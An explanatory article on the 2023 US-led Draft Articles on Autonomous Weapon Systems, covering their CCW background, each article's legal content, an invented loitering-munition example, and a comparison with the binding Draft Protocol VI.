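# The 2023 US-led Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems

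## Where the Draft Articles came from

The Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems are a seven-article diplomatic proposal on how the existing law of war applies to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States presented the text to a United Nations expert group in Geneva in March 2023. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by the operator. Some weapons of this kind are old. The United States, in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, gave the examples of Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system, both of which react faster than a human gunner could.

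The Draft Articles create no legal obligation. A group of mostly Latin American, African and Asian states wants a binding treaty instead and has drafted one, known as Draft Protocol VI. The two texts reflect a disagreement over whether existing law is enough, provided that states spell out what it requires.

### The treaty, its protocols and the consensus rule

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states concluded in Geneva in 1980. The CCW is a framework treaty, so its main text covers procedures such as joining, leaving and adding to the treaty, while the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war.

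A protocol binds only the states that consent to it. Under the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may accept others at any time. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have must still observe it among themselves. A state can withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year runs out, its obligations last until the fighting ends. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined the treaty. Of these, 111 have accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants. The laser protocol, adopted in 1995, is the nearest precedent for a treaty on a new technology, because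 states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapon.

Any party may propose a new protocol, but getting one adopted is much harder because the parties decide by consensus, which means that any state can block a decision by objecting. A state that dislikes a draft can let the others adopt it and then decline to join, or it can object and prevent the forum from adopting the protocol at all. In *Taking on the War-Builders*, written for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Acheson (2023) calls the CCW "veto-based" for this reason. The United States defends the rule, arguing that work in forums that leave out interested states or do not require consensus may produce fragmented and divergent approaches.

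The Draft Articles are a working paper, the first stage of this process. A state emails a working paper to the secretariat, preferably a week before a session, and the secretariat formats and circulates it. Nobody votes on it, and it binds no one, including its sponsors. UNODA lists six for 2023, from Austria, the State of Palestine, Pakistan, the US-led group, Russia and the sponsors of Draft Protocol VI. The US-led paper is numbered CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4, as the fourth working paper of that year. Its sponsors nevertheless wrote it in the voice of the whole membership, so that the group could have adopted it almost unchanged. It opens with "The High Contracting Parties", who then "affirm" the articles.

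### The rules that the articles apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. It does not mention autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes IHL's rules as technology neutral, meaning they apply to a new weapon as they do to a rifle. An annex to the Draft Articles restates four of these rules.

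Some weapons are by nature unlawful to use, either because they cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering or because they are inherently indiscriminate. A weapon that injures with fragments X-rays cannot detect causes unnecessary suffering, since the fragments make wounds harder to treat without helping the attacker. A long-range rocket so inaccurate that it might land anywhere in a large city would be inherently indiscriminate.

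Distinction means that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries ammunition to the front can qualify, but a school does not unless soldiers use it.

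Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Shelling one army truck parked in a crowded market would very probably break this rule, while shelling the same truck on an empty road would not. The test depends on what the attacker expected before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

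Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian factors. If bombing an arms factory at night, after the day shift has gone home, achieves as much as bombing it at noon, the commander should wait for night.

All of these duties fall on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* states that the humans who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with IHL, and the United States agrees. An autonomous weapon changes the timing, because the commander has to judge an attack before the weapon has picked its target, and so has to judge what the weapon is likely to do. However, the ICRC (2026) has called for new binding rules with clear prohibitions and restrictions, while the United States holds that IHL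 already supplies the framework and that states should now explain how it applies.

### How the expert group reached 2023

States began to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2013, Boulanin recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. In 2016 the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. Its best-known product is a list of eleven Guiding Principles, which it completed and the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, and humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Other principles cover hacking, the acquisition of weapons by terrorist groups and the protection of peaceful technology, and one warns against treating machines as if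 they were human. The list does not define autonomous weapons or ban any kind of them, and the states affirmed it without prejudice to later discussions.

In 2021 the GGE failed to reach consensus on a substantive report. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia, along with India and Cuba, which opposed most elements of the draft. The Belgian chair could issue the text only as a summary under the chair's sole responsibility. The December 2021 Review Conference then had little to build on and mostly renewed the group's old mandate. Sixteen disappointed states issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of the consensus practice. They did not name Russia, but Boulanin interprets the statement as aimed at Russia.

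The next session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted it postponed, arguing among other things that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days in, delegates were still debating whether the meeting could take place. The new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, eventually made it informal, which still allowed states to discuss one another's written proposals. In July the chair's draft report had language on limits for autonomous weapons, human control and state responsibility, but nearly all of it was removed before adoption. The final report kept a recommendation that the group "intensify" its consideration of proposals in 2023.

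The parties used that verb in the new mandate in November 2022, when they instructed the GGE to intensify its consideration of proposals and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, observe that this essentially extended the previous mandate. The new mandate cited the existing protocols as an example and also allowed for "other options", so either a binding protocol or a voluntary text would have satisfied it.

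By then there were ten written proposals, which Boulanin groups by whether their sponsors considered IHL sufficient. The United States and its partners, the United Kingdom in a separate paper, and Russia thought it was, and offered voluntary measures to support it. The rest thought new limits were necessary. Yet support was growing on both sides for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The US delegation accepted that its proposal could fit this approach, but refused to say in advance whether the result should be binding, repeating that "form should follow function".

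### The forerunner of 2022

The Draft Articles developed directly from one of those ten proposals, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The same six states circulated it in March of that year, and the UN issued it as a working paper in August. The United States later explained that the sponsors wanted to turn the GGE's past consensus conclusions into a document that could guide state practice. Many of the proposal's paragraphs end with a reference to an earlier GGE report. This is useful in a group that works by consensus, because it is awkward for a state to reject wording that it has already approved. But relying on approved wording also limits how far such a paper can go beyond existing agreement.

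Campaigners who followed the March 2023 session treated the Draft Articles as a revision of the 2022 paper. Stop Killer Robots' *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023) refers to a "revised joint proposal". But the form changed considerably. The 2022 paper has 36 numbered paragraphs in eleven sections and reads like a compilation. The 2023 text has seven articles, laid out like those of a treaty, with the quoted material moved to annexes. It also replaces "good practices" with "prohibitions and other regulatory measures".

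The new layout matches a US proposal made at an online consultation on 20 February 2023, three weeks before the date on the first revision of the Draft Articles. According to Varella's *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (2023), the US delegation suggested that the group discuss characterisation, prohibitions, regulations and accountability, to take account of the two-tier approach. The Draft Articles follow that order, from a definition in the preamble to an article on accountability near the end. The 2022 paper had also separated forbidden weapons from other restrictions, but not until paragraph 16.

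The definition was new. In 2022 the six states had avoided one and used the GGE's phrase, "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). They added only that the paper might matter most where the operator had not picked a specific target before activation. The 2023 wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, but adds "identify" and "with lethal force". The US military had written its definition to describe systems such as Phalanx and the Aegis naval air defence system. The 2023 definition therefore covers weapons the United States has used for decades, and states that adopt it are unlikely to want the whole class banned.

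The prohibitions changed much less than the new title suggests. The 2022 paper already ruled out weapons designed for attacks on the civilian population, weapons designed to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, and autonomous functions designed for attacks outside the responsibility of a human command. The Draft Articles keep all three, adding civilian objects, such as houses, to the first and naming "commanders and operators" in the last. Article 36's *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023), a commentary by a British campaign group, criticizes the revised paper for adding little clarity about what would be prohibited beyond existing legal obligations, and the comparison supports this criticism.

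Most of the new substance is in the regulations. The 2022 paper gave distinction, proportionality and precautions a paragraph each, which did little more than restate the general rule. The Draft Articles give each its own article, with factors for commanders to weigh and measures for them to consider. Another article covers a combatant's reliance on autonomous functions and adds a standard of due diligence.

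The 2023 text also shortened or dropped parts of the 2022 document. Four paragraphs on legal review, a state's own check on whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, became one item in a list. The operative text no longer includes independent ethics reviews or safeguards against hacking, although the annexed Guiding Principles still mention the safeguards. Under the 2022 document, the parties would have declared that they intended to implement the principles "as appropriate", to share their experience voluntarily and to keep the document under review. No article of the 2023 text contains such a pledge. The text ends with a disclaimer that the articles do not create any legal obligation or authorise departure from one.

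Canada argued in March 2023 that a voluntary text would not prevent states from pursuing a binding treaty once they had agreed on definitions. Acheson replies that certain states have deliberately drawn out the search for definitions to prevent binding rules.

The Draft Articles are also easy to confuse with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched outside the GGE in February 2023. The declaration covers military AI in general. Varella notes that the declaration, unlike the US position in the GGE, does not recognise that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited.

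### Versions and sponsors

The first revision is dated 13 March 2023, three days after the GGE's March session closed. The sponsors revised the paper once more that year and resubmitted it under the same title in 2024 and 2025. No sponsor has withdrawn between versions.

| Document | Sponsors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/WP.4/Rev.1 (13 March 2023) | Australia, Canada, Japan, Republic of Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |
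| 2023/WP.4/Rev.2 | The same, plus Poland | 7 |
| 2024/WP.10 | The same, plus Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 10 |
| 2025/WP.7 | The same, plus Czechia | 11 |

UNODA lists Poland as having joined the signatories. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the three Baltic states as having joined, and UNODA's page for the 2025 sessions lists Czechia. All five are NATO members in Central and Eastern Europe. France and Germany never signed, and have worked on their own papers with other European states.

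The text appears to have changed little when Poland joined. The United States quoted long passages of Rev.2 in its 2024 submission, and they match Rev.1 almost word for word. Rev.2 refers to civilian harm "excessive in proportion to" the military advantage, where Rev.1 has "in relation to". It also drops "inter alia" from the sentence in Article 2 that lists distinction, proportionality and precautions. Neither change adds or removes a prohibition.

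## What the seven articles require

The Draft Articles follow the two-tier approach. Article 1 deals with autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and Articles 2 to 6 regulate the use of all others. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that this structure suits a text describing existing law as well as one creating new rules. The sponsors set out to describe existing law and suggest ways to comply with it, as Article 7 confirms.

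The verbs in the 13 March 2023 text show how firmly Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States meant each provision.

| Wording | Where it appears | Force |
|---|---|---|
| "must", "must not" | Three design bans (Art. 1); good faith and due diligence (Art. 2); intent to strike military objectives (Art. 3); no attack that the commander judges excessive (Art. 4) | Firm rule |
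| "may only" | Development of weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control (Art. 1) | Firm condition |
| "need to" | Adequate reliability (Art. 3); assessment of precautions (Art. 5) | Requirement in softer wording |
| "should" | Testing and legal review (Art. 1); information for judging proportionality (Art. 4); all of Art. 6 | Recommendation |
| "may include", "may need to" | Particular precautions, and use of an autonomous weapon as a precaution (Art. 5) | Example or option |

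The articles use firm verbs mostly for duties that IHL already imposes on the user of any weapon. They use "should" or "may" for most measures specific to autonomous weapons, such as time limits and clear controls. The main exceptions are Article 1's condition on development and Article 2's standard for relying on autonomous functions.

### Article 1: design and development

Article 1 restates the existing ban on weapons that are by nature unlawful to use and adds three bans on design. A system must not be designed to target civilians or civilian objects, or to spread terror among the civilian population. It must not be designed to conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. It also must not be designed to conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

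These bans prohibit very little. The first would cover a drone programmed to attack shoppers in a market, but attacking shoppers was already unlawful with any weapon. It would not cover software that often mistakes buses for troop carriers, because the designers meant it to find troop carriers. Because of the word "invariably", the ban on excessive harm would not cover a weapon that caused such harm in nine attacks out of ten. The United States argued in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that using an autonomous weapon gives nobody a basis for escaping legal responsibility. If one accepts that view, the ban concerning responsibility is hard to break, and perhaps only a machine that started attacks without any human order would fall under it.

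The prohibition is narrow partly because of the two-tier structure, which regulates weapons that are lawful in some circumstances rather than banning them. But the sponsors also set a high threshold, prohibiting only systems that cannot comply with IHL "under any circumstances". The ICRC's 2025 position paper applies a stricter test to indiscriminate weapons, requiring that users be able to employ a weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A weapon built for city fighting that could be used lawfully only in an empty desert would fail the ICRC's test but might pass the sponsors'.

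The second paragraph of Article 1 adds that states may develop an autonomous weapon only if its effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. The software that confuses buses with troop carriers would probably fail this condition, at least for use on roads with buses. To meet the condition, developers should test the weapon rigorously, and lawyers should review whether forces can use it in line with both principles. Developers should also consider design features that limit the types of target or the duration, area and scale of operation. One such feature is a mechanism that switches the weapon off or destroys it.

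The articles use "should" for legal review, whereas Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires the many states that have joined it to review new weapons. The United States is not a party to that treaty, which may explain the weaker wording.

Two of the suggested features concern bias. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. The GCSP (2024), a security policy centre in Geneva, told the GGE that people defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous, so human control can become "nominal". Unintended bias is in the software. For instance, a recognition system trained mostly on pictures of European roads might misjudge farm vehicles elsewhere. The Draft Articles suggest that developers consider ways to reduce both kinds of bias, but set no standard that a weapon must meet.

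The ICRC also reads existing law more strictly on predictability. If a weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, the ICRC considers its use equivalent to "blind firing" and the weapon indiscriminate by nature. It is especially worried about systems that keep learning after activation. Article 1 requires that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, but not that anyone can explain them. Engineers could test a recognition system ten thousand times and learn how often it errs without learning why. That might satisfy Article 1 if conditions in battle resembled those in the tests, but an enemy could use decoys or jam sensors to make them differ. The ICRC doubts that such probabilities would let a commander anticipate the effects of complex swarms at all.

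An autonomous weapon's decisions may be hard to explain. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, many of the scientists and technology experts at a May 2025 symposium acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions.

### Article 2: relying on the weapon

Article 2 repeats that attacks with autonomous weapons must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under the article, combatants who rely on a weapon to identify, select or engage targets must do so in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and with due diligence in applying the three rules. Whether their reliance is lawful "may depend on" how well they expect the function to perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is.

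A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has a good case for relying on an automatic gun because it has only seconds to act. Officers planning a strike for the following week cannot claim urgency and would have to explain why a person could not select the target. Cases between these two are harder to judge. The article does not rank the factors, so it gives commanders little guidance on how much poor performance an emergency can excuse.

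The United States holds that reliance makes these weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons", but not inherently unlawful. In its 2024 submission, it argues that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. On this view, a machine may establish a fact, such as that an object has the shape and heat of a tank, while the person who launches the weapon remains responsible for the lawfulness of the attack.

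The ICRC also assigns the legal judgement to people, but requires more of them. Because users do not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, they must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time. The Draft Articles leave such limits to the discretion of developers and commanders. They also do not settle when an attack begins, which is disputed. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, so a commander cannot postpone the legal assessment until the weapon finds a target.

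### Articles 3 to 5: planning an attack

Article 3 applies the principle of distinction. Commanders and operators must intend either to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to keep the enemy out of a place that is itself a military objective, such as a mountain pass, by operating the weapon there. The word "potential" allows a commander to launch a weapon at a class of targets without knowing which one it will hit.

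The weapon also needs "adequate reliability" for the circumstances. The article gives no number, because a weapon that wrongly attacks one object in a hundred might be acceptable far out at sea but intolerable on a motorway. The ICRC gives no number either, asking for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. But without a figure, or at least a method for setting one, two armies could get the same test results for the same weapon and disagree about whether it is reliable enough.

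Article 4 forbids commanders to use the weapon, or authorise its use, when they have assessed that the expected civilian harm will be excessive. In this assessment they should consider all relevant information available, which may include how many civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area during the operation, how well the weapon tells targets apart, how much danger striking those targets poses to civilians, and how effective any precautions are. They weigh the expected harm against the military value of the operation, for example in protecting friendly forces or diverting the enemy. The list does not include indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on the grid, which the ICRC says commanders must count if it is reasonably foreseeable.

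Read literally, Article 4 would not prohibit an attack by a commander who never makes an assessment. Existing international humanitarian law is broader. According to the ICRC, it prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to find out whether the attack will do so.

Article 5 is also weaker than the IHL rule it is based on. Commanders and planners "need to assess" which precautions are feasible, but IHL obliges them to take those precautions, as the annex to the Draft Articles acknowledges. The options include moving the operation to a place or time with fewer civilians, giving warnings, monitoring the weapon, and choosing smaller munitions that achieve at least as much. The list omits cancelling or suspending an attack, although IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to stop an attack once it becomes apparent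 that it is unlawful. Monitoring protects few civilians if nobody can stop the weapon, so the ICRC wants designs that let a user intervene or, where that is not feasible, weapons that neutralise themselves.

### The argument that autonomy protects civilians

Under the final clause of Article 5, commanders and planners "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon, among other weapons and courses of action, when using it could itself be a feasible precaution. The duty to spare civilians, usually a source of concern about autonomous weapons, would then be a reason to use one.

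The United States argues in its 2024 submission that autonomous weapons can help protect civilians. It says that software combining several sensors can identify targets more accurately, and that a weapon that strikes a chosen point from a chosen angle can apply force more precisely. Advanced systems can also give commanders time to gather information before they order a counter-strike. The United States compares this with an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. It concludes that IHL may encourage autonomous weapons where they reduce the risk to civilians, and that new bans could leave armies using "dumb" weapons instead of "smart" ones. Japan backs the idea as a co-sponsor of the Draft Articles, whose preamble notes in a single sentence that the technologies could improve the protection of civilians and that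 there are risks of misuse and unintended engagements.

The ICRC objects that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping other feasible precautions, including those that a different weapon would allow. Some autonomous weapons act too fast for a person to intervene, and some uses make it impossible to warn civilians. If another weapon would allow intervention or a warning and so reduce the harm, the law may require commanders to choose it.

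The clause does not strictly contradict this, since it places autonomous weapons "among other weapons". But it directs planners to consider autonomy as a possible safeguard without mentioning that the safeguard might be to avoid it. The US argument is also conditional. It describes what the technology can do and gives no figures comparing civilian harm. Several of the benefits, such as better identification and awareness of nearby civilians, would equally help a person who makes each decision to fire. The case is much stronger for missile defence, where human reactions are too slow and the target is itself a weapon.

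### Articles 6 and 7: accountability and legal status

Under Article 6, states should deploy autonomous weapons only within their general system for implementing IHL, which includes legal training, domestic law that can hold personnel accountable, a responsible chain of human command, and procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations. States should also provide guidance, easily understood controls, training on what the weapon can and cannot do, and rules of engagement that restrict its use.

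Much of this resembles US practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" and tests in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which the Draft Articles do not require of other states.

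The United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. It argues that states are responsible for what their armed forces do and individuals for their own violations, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Article 6 does not call for such logs. Accountability is harder to establish when everyone behaves properly. If a commander relies in good faith on a well-tested weapon and it hits a bus, Article 2 suggests that the reliance was lawful. Article 6 would still call for a report and a review, but it leaves open whether anyone would owe the victims compensation. The same problem arises when a conventional missile malfunctions, but it would arise more often with autonomous weapons if they made errors in choosing targets as well as in hitting them.

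Under Article 7, the Draft Articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". A "must" in the text therefore binds a state only where IHL already does. Because the articles authorize no derogation, an army also could not defend an unlawful attack by showing that it had worked through the list in Article 5 or by relying on the narrow wording of Article 4.

### Targeting people and human control

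No article bars autonomous weapons that target people. The definition covers systems that use lethal force, and the annex includes combatants among lawful targets. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC recommended adding a ban on such weapons to the group's draft report. It argues that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoot, and that a wounded soldier can gain legal protection within seconds. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The use of other objects can change, as when a utility truck carries soldiers on one trip and fleeing families on the next. The Draft Articles allow any military objective as a target, which leaves the commander to judge whether the weapon can handle such changes.

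The articles also contain no separate requirement of human control. The United States prefers to speak of judgement, because an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control but exercises little judgement. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the sponsors left that phrase out of the articles too. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC accepted that a treaty might not name human control as a requirement, provided that the principle guided its drafting and interpretation, but the ICRC would secure control through compulsory limits on targets, time and area.

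### An invented example: two hours over 100 square kilometres

A loitering munition is an aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class munitions among systems that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. The following case and its figures are invented. An army wants to send one munition over a 10 km by 10 km square for two hours to find and strike armoured vehicles. A main road crosses the square, and a village lies in one corner.

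The munition easily passes the three design bans because it is meant for armoured vehicles and a commander will launch it. Meeting the condition on anticipating and controlling effects takes more work. The developer should test the software on lorries, tractors and armoured ambulances, in dust and at night, and against decoys. Lawyers should review the results. The developer should also consider a boundary that the munition cannot cross, a timer that disarms it after two hours, and training images that include local vehicles.

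Suppose tests show that the software mistakes one lorry in 200 for an armoured vehicle, and the munition would inspect 40 lorries during its flight. If the errors are independent and no real target appears first, the chance that it attacks a lorry is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 percent. If the flight lasts 30 minutes and the munition inspects ten lorries, the chance falls to about 5 percent, but the munition is also less likely to find a tank.

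The Draft Articles do not specify whether either figure is "adequate" under Article 3, so the commander has to decide. Article 2 makes the alternatives and the urgency relevant. The commander has a better argument for relying on the software if an armoured column is about to overrun a position than if the enemy is parked and a drone operator could pick out each tank. Under Article 4, the commander must not launch after concluding that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and should consider the traffic, the village and the likely number of tanks. Article 5 requires the commander to assess feasible precautions, such as excluding the village and the road, flying when traffic is light, or watching the flight over a video link. The commander may also need to consider whether this munition would endanger fewer civilians than artillery fire.

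The ICRC would probably stop the original plan earlier. It accepts tanks as targets, but it calls an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike.

Before the launch, the state should train the commander and operator on the error rate and the conditions that raise it, give them controls they can understand, and issue rules of engagement, which might forbid flights over busy roads. If the munition hits a lorry in a possible violation of IHL, the unit should report the incident. The state should then investigate whether the cause was the software, the traffic estimate or the commander's decision, and take appropriate action, including against any personnel at fault.

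## How the Draft Articles differ from Draft Protocol VI

*Draft Protocol VI* (2022) would add a sixth protocol to the CCW, binding on every state that chose to join it. Argentina and ten other states submitted it to the GGE's July 2022 session, four months after the US-led group had circulated the forerunner of the Draft Articles. The ten were Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that an informal Group of 10, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, had already argued for a protocol that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people. Argentina and nine other states followed this up with *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

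Draft Protocol VI's sponsors submitted a revised draft in May 2023. UNODA lists fourteen sponsors for it, the original eleven plus Colombia, Palestine and Peru. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, however, the sponsors counted thirteen delegations in both years, and sixteen after Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic added their support. No state has sponsored both Draft Protocol VI and the Draft Articles.

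The 2024 submission, included in a United Nations report on autonomous weapons, also summarises the revised draft. The provisions quoted below date from 2022, and the account of the 2023 changes is based on the sponsors' summary.

### The two texts point by point

| | Draft Articles (2023) | Draft Protocol VI (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None of their own | Binding on states that join |
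| Definition | Can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator | Selects, targets and engages "to apply force without human intervention" |
| Acts covered | Design, development, deployment, use | Development, production, possession, acquisition, deployment, transfer, use |
| Weapons ruled out | Those that nobody could ever use in line with IHL | Those meant for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use breaches IHL or the dictates of public conscience |
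| Human control | No separate requirement | Required throughout the life of any weapon with autonomy |
| Bias | Developers should consider ways to reduce it | No reliance on data sets that can perpetuate or amplify social bias |
| Environment | No provision | No lasting environmental damage |
| Legal review | Recommended | Compulsory, including after self-learning changes a weapon |
| Transparency | No provision | Required for all aspects of development |
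| Follow-up | No provision | Annual reports and an annual conference |

The list of acts makes a large practical difference. Suppose a country buys autonomous munitions abroad, stores them for ten years and then resells them. The Draft Articles have rules for the developer and for any army that deploys the munitions, but none for the sale. Under Draft Protocol VI, the seller, the buyer and the owner would each break the treaty if the munitions were of a prohibited kind. The ban on possession also implies that states would have to get rid of existing stocks, although the 2022 text sets no deadline or procedure.

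The definitions differ mainly over the word "lethal". An autonomous launcher that fires stun grenades would fall under Draft Protocol VI but arguably not under the Draft Articles. In the United Nations report, Costa Rica defends the wider wording, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon rather than on its design. China, which belongs to neither group of sponsors, warns in the same report that dropping lethality would complicate the talks and stall them further.

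Some clauses of Draft Protocol VI are much broader than its definition. The clause on the environment refers to "weapon systems" without mentioning autonomy. Taken literally, it would oblige a state to ensure that even its ordinary artillery does no lasting environmental damage, which few armies could promise. The clause on bias is also hard to satisfy. A developer can show that it looked for bias in its training data and reduced it, but can hardly prove that the data could never perpetuate any. The Draft Articles require far less, and an army could comply with them without doing much. At least one of their sponsors, Canada, does take bias seriously. It told the Secretary-General in 2024 that bias in the programming of weapons was a primary concern.

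The duty of transparency would probably meet the most resistance from states that develop these weapons. It covers "all aspects" of development and has no exception for military secrets. But another clause of the same article makes sharing good practice in weapons reviews voluntary, and a third allows for national security and commercial confidentiality in research. It is therefore unclear how much a state would have to disclose.

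Draft Protocol VI would also make more people accountable. States would have to register and track autonomous weapons so that the people who developed and made them, as well as the chain of command, could answer for failures. Article 6 of the Draft Articles mentions only a state's own personnel. However, Draft Protocol VI provides for no inspectors, court or penalties. Each state would pass its own laws to prevent violations, settle problems by consultation and report annually on its own compliance. Other governments could at least question those reports.

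The Draft Articles and Draft Protocol VI have much in common. Both follow the two-tier approach, and both rule out weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, in wording close to the GGE's 2019 report. The 2023 revision of Draft Protocol VI brought the two texts closer. Its sponsors moved the regulations into a separate article and say they incorporated elements of the Draft Articles there. Article 36 warns, though, that the shared two-tier label can hide wide differences.

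The 2022 draft contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although the Group of 10 had asked for one a year earlier. The sponsors' summary of the 2023 revision doesn't mention one either. Palestine, one of the sponsors, proposed such a ban in a separate paper.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the CCW's discussions in 2013, according to UNODA. Draft Protocol VI defines it in two parts. The first is the level of human judgement and intervention needed to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability in decisions on using a weapon. This is close to circular, because it gives the purpose of control but not the amount needed to achieve it. The second part is more concrete: operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, interact with it as necessary, and deactivate it or abort its operation.

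The definition allows the operator's interaction to be "either directive or preventive", so the power to stop an attack can count as well as the power to order one. A person does not have to approve every shot. A ship's automatic gun would probably pass if its crew can watch it and switch it off. This matters because the US-led states would be unlikely to accept a treaty that banned such guns.

The 2023 revision describes control in more detail. The sponsors' summary refers to human limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and to clear procedures for informing the people in charge. It also mentions rigorous testing and limits on the complexity of data processing, so that people can understand, explain and predict what a weapon does. Article 1 of the Draft Articles contains almost the same four limits, but presents them as options that developers should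 consider, while the revised protocol would make them part of a binding duty.

An annex to the Draft Articles repeats a 2018 GGE conclusion that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation "to the extent possible or feasible". An army could argue that intervention was not feasible because the enemy was jamming its radio links. Draft Protocol VI does not allow this excuse, because it includes the ability to abort in its definition of control.

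Canada's position is stricter than the text it sponsored. It told the Secretary-General that weapons able to operate without a degree of human control and accountability would not comply with IHL, and that it opposes fully autonomous systems partly for this reason. It prefers the word "involvement", which it understands to cover judgement and control. Israel argued at the GGE in March 2023 that IHL does not require human control, because it does not prescribe how states should comply with its rules. According to Acheson, Mexico and Chile replied that this reasoning would remove the justification for the CCW itself, which exists to regulate particular weapons in addition to the general law.

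### The word "and" in the 2022 prohibition

Article 3 of the 2022 draft bans autonomous weapons whose functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban applies only to a weapon that meets both conditions.

This leads to odd results. An autonomous gun that nobody can supervise or switch off, placed where only enemy tanks can come, is outside human control. But if it hits only tanks, its use may comply with IHL, so the ban does not apply. The ban also does not apply to an autonomous rocket launcher with a reliable off switch, even if its rockets might land anywhere in a city, because an operator controls it. IHL already forbids anyone to use such a launcher, but the protocol's ban on making, owning and selling would not cover it.

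The clause's reference to public conscience could still make the ban depend on human control alone. It echoes the Martens Clause, the principle of IHL that humanity and public conscience still protect people in war where no treaty covers the case. If leaving a machine to kill without human control offends public conscience in itself, any weapon that meets the first condition also meets the second. But a state that wanted to keep such a weapon would deny that premise, and the draft gives nobody the authority to decide.

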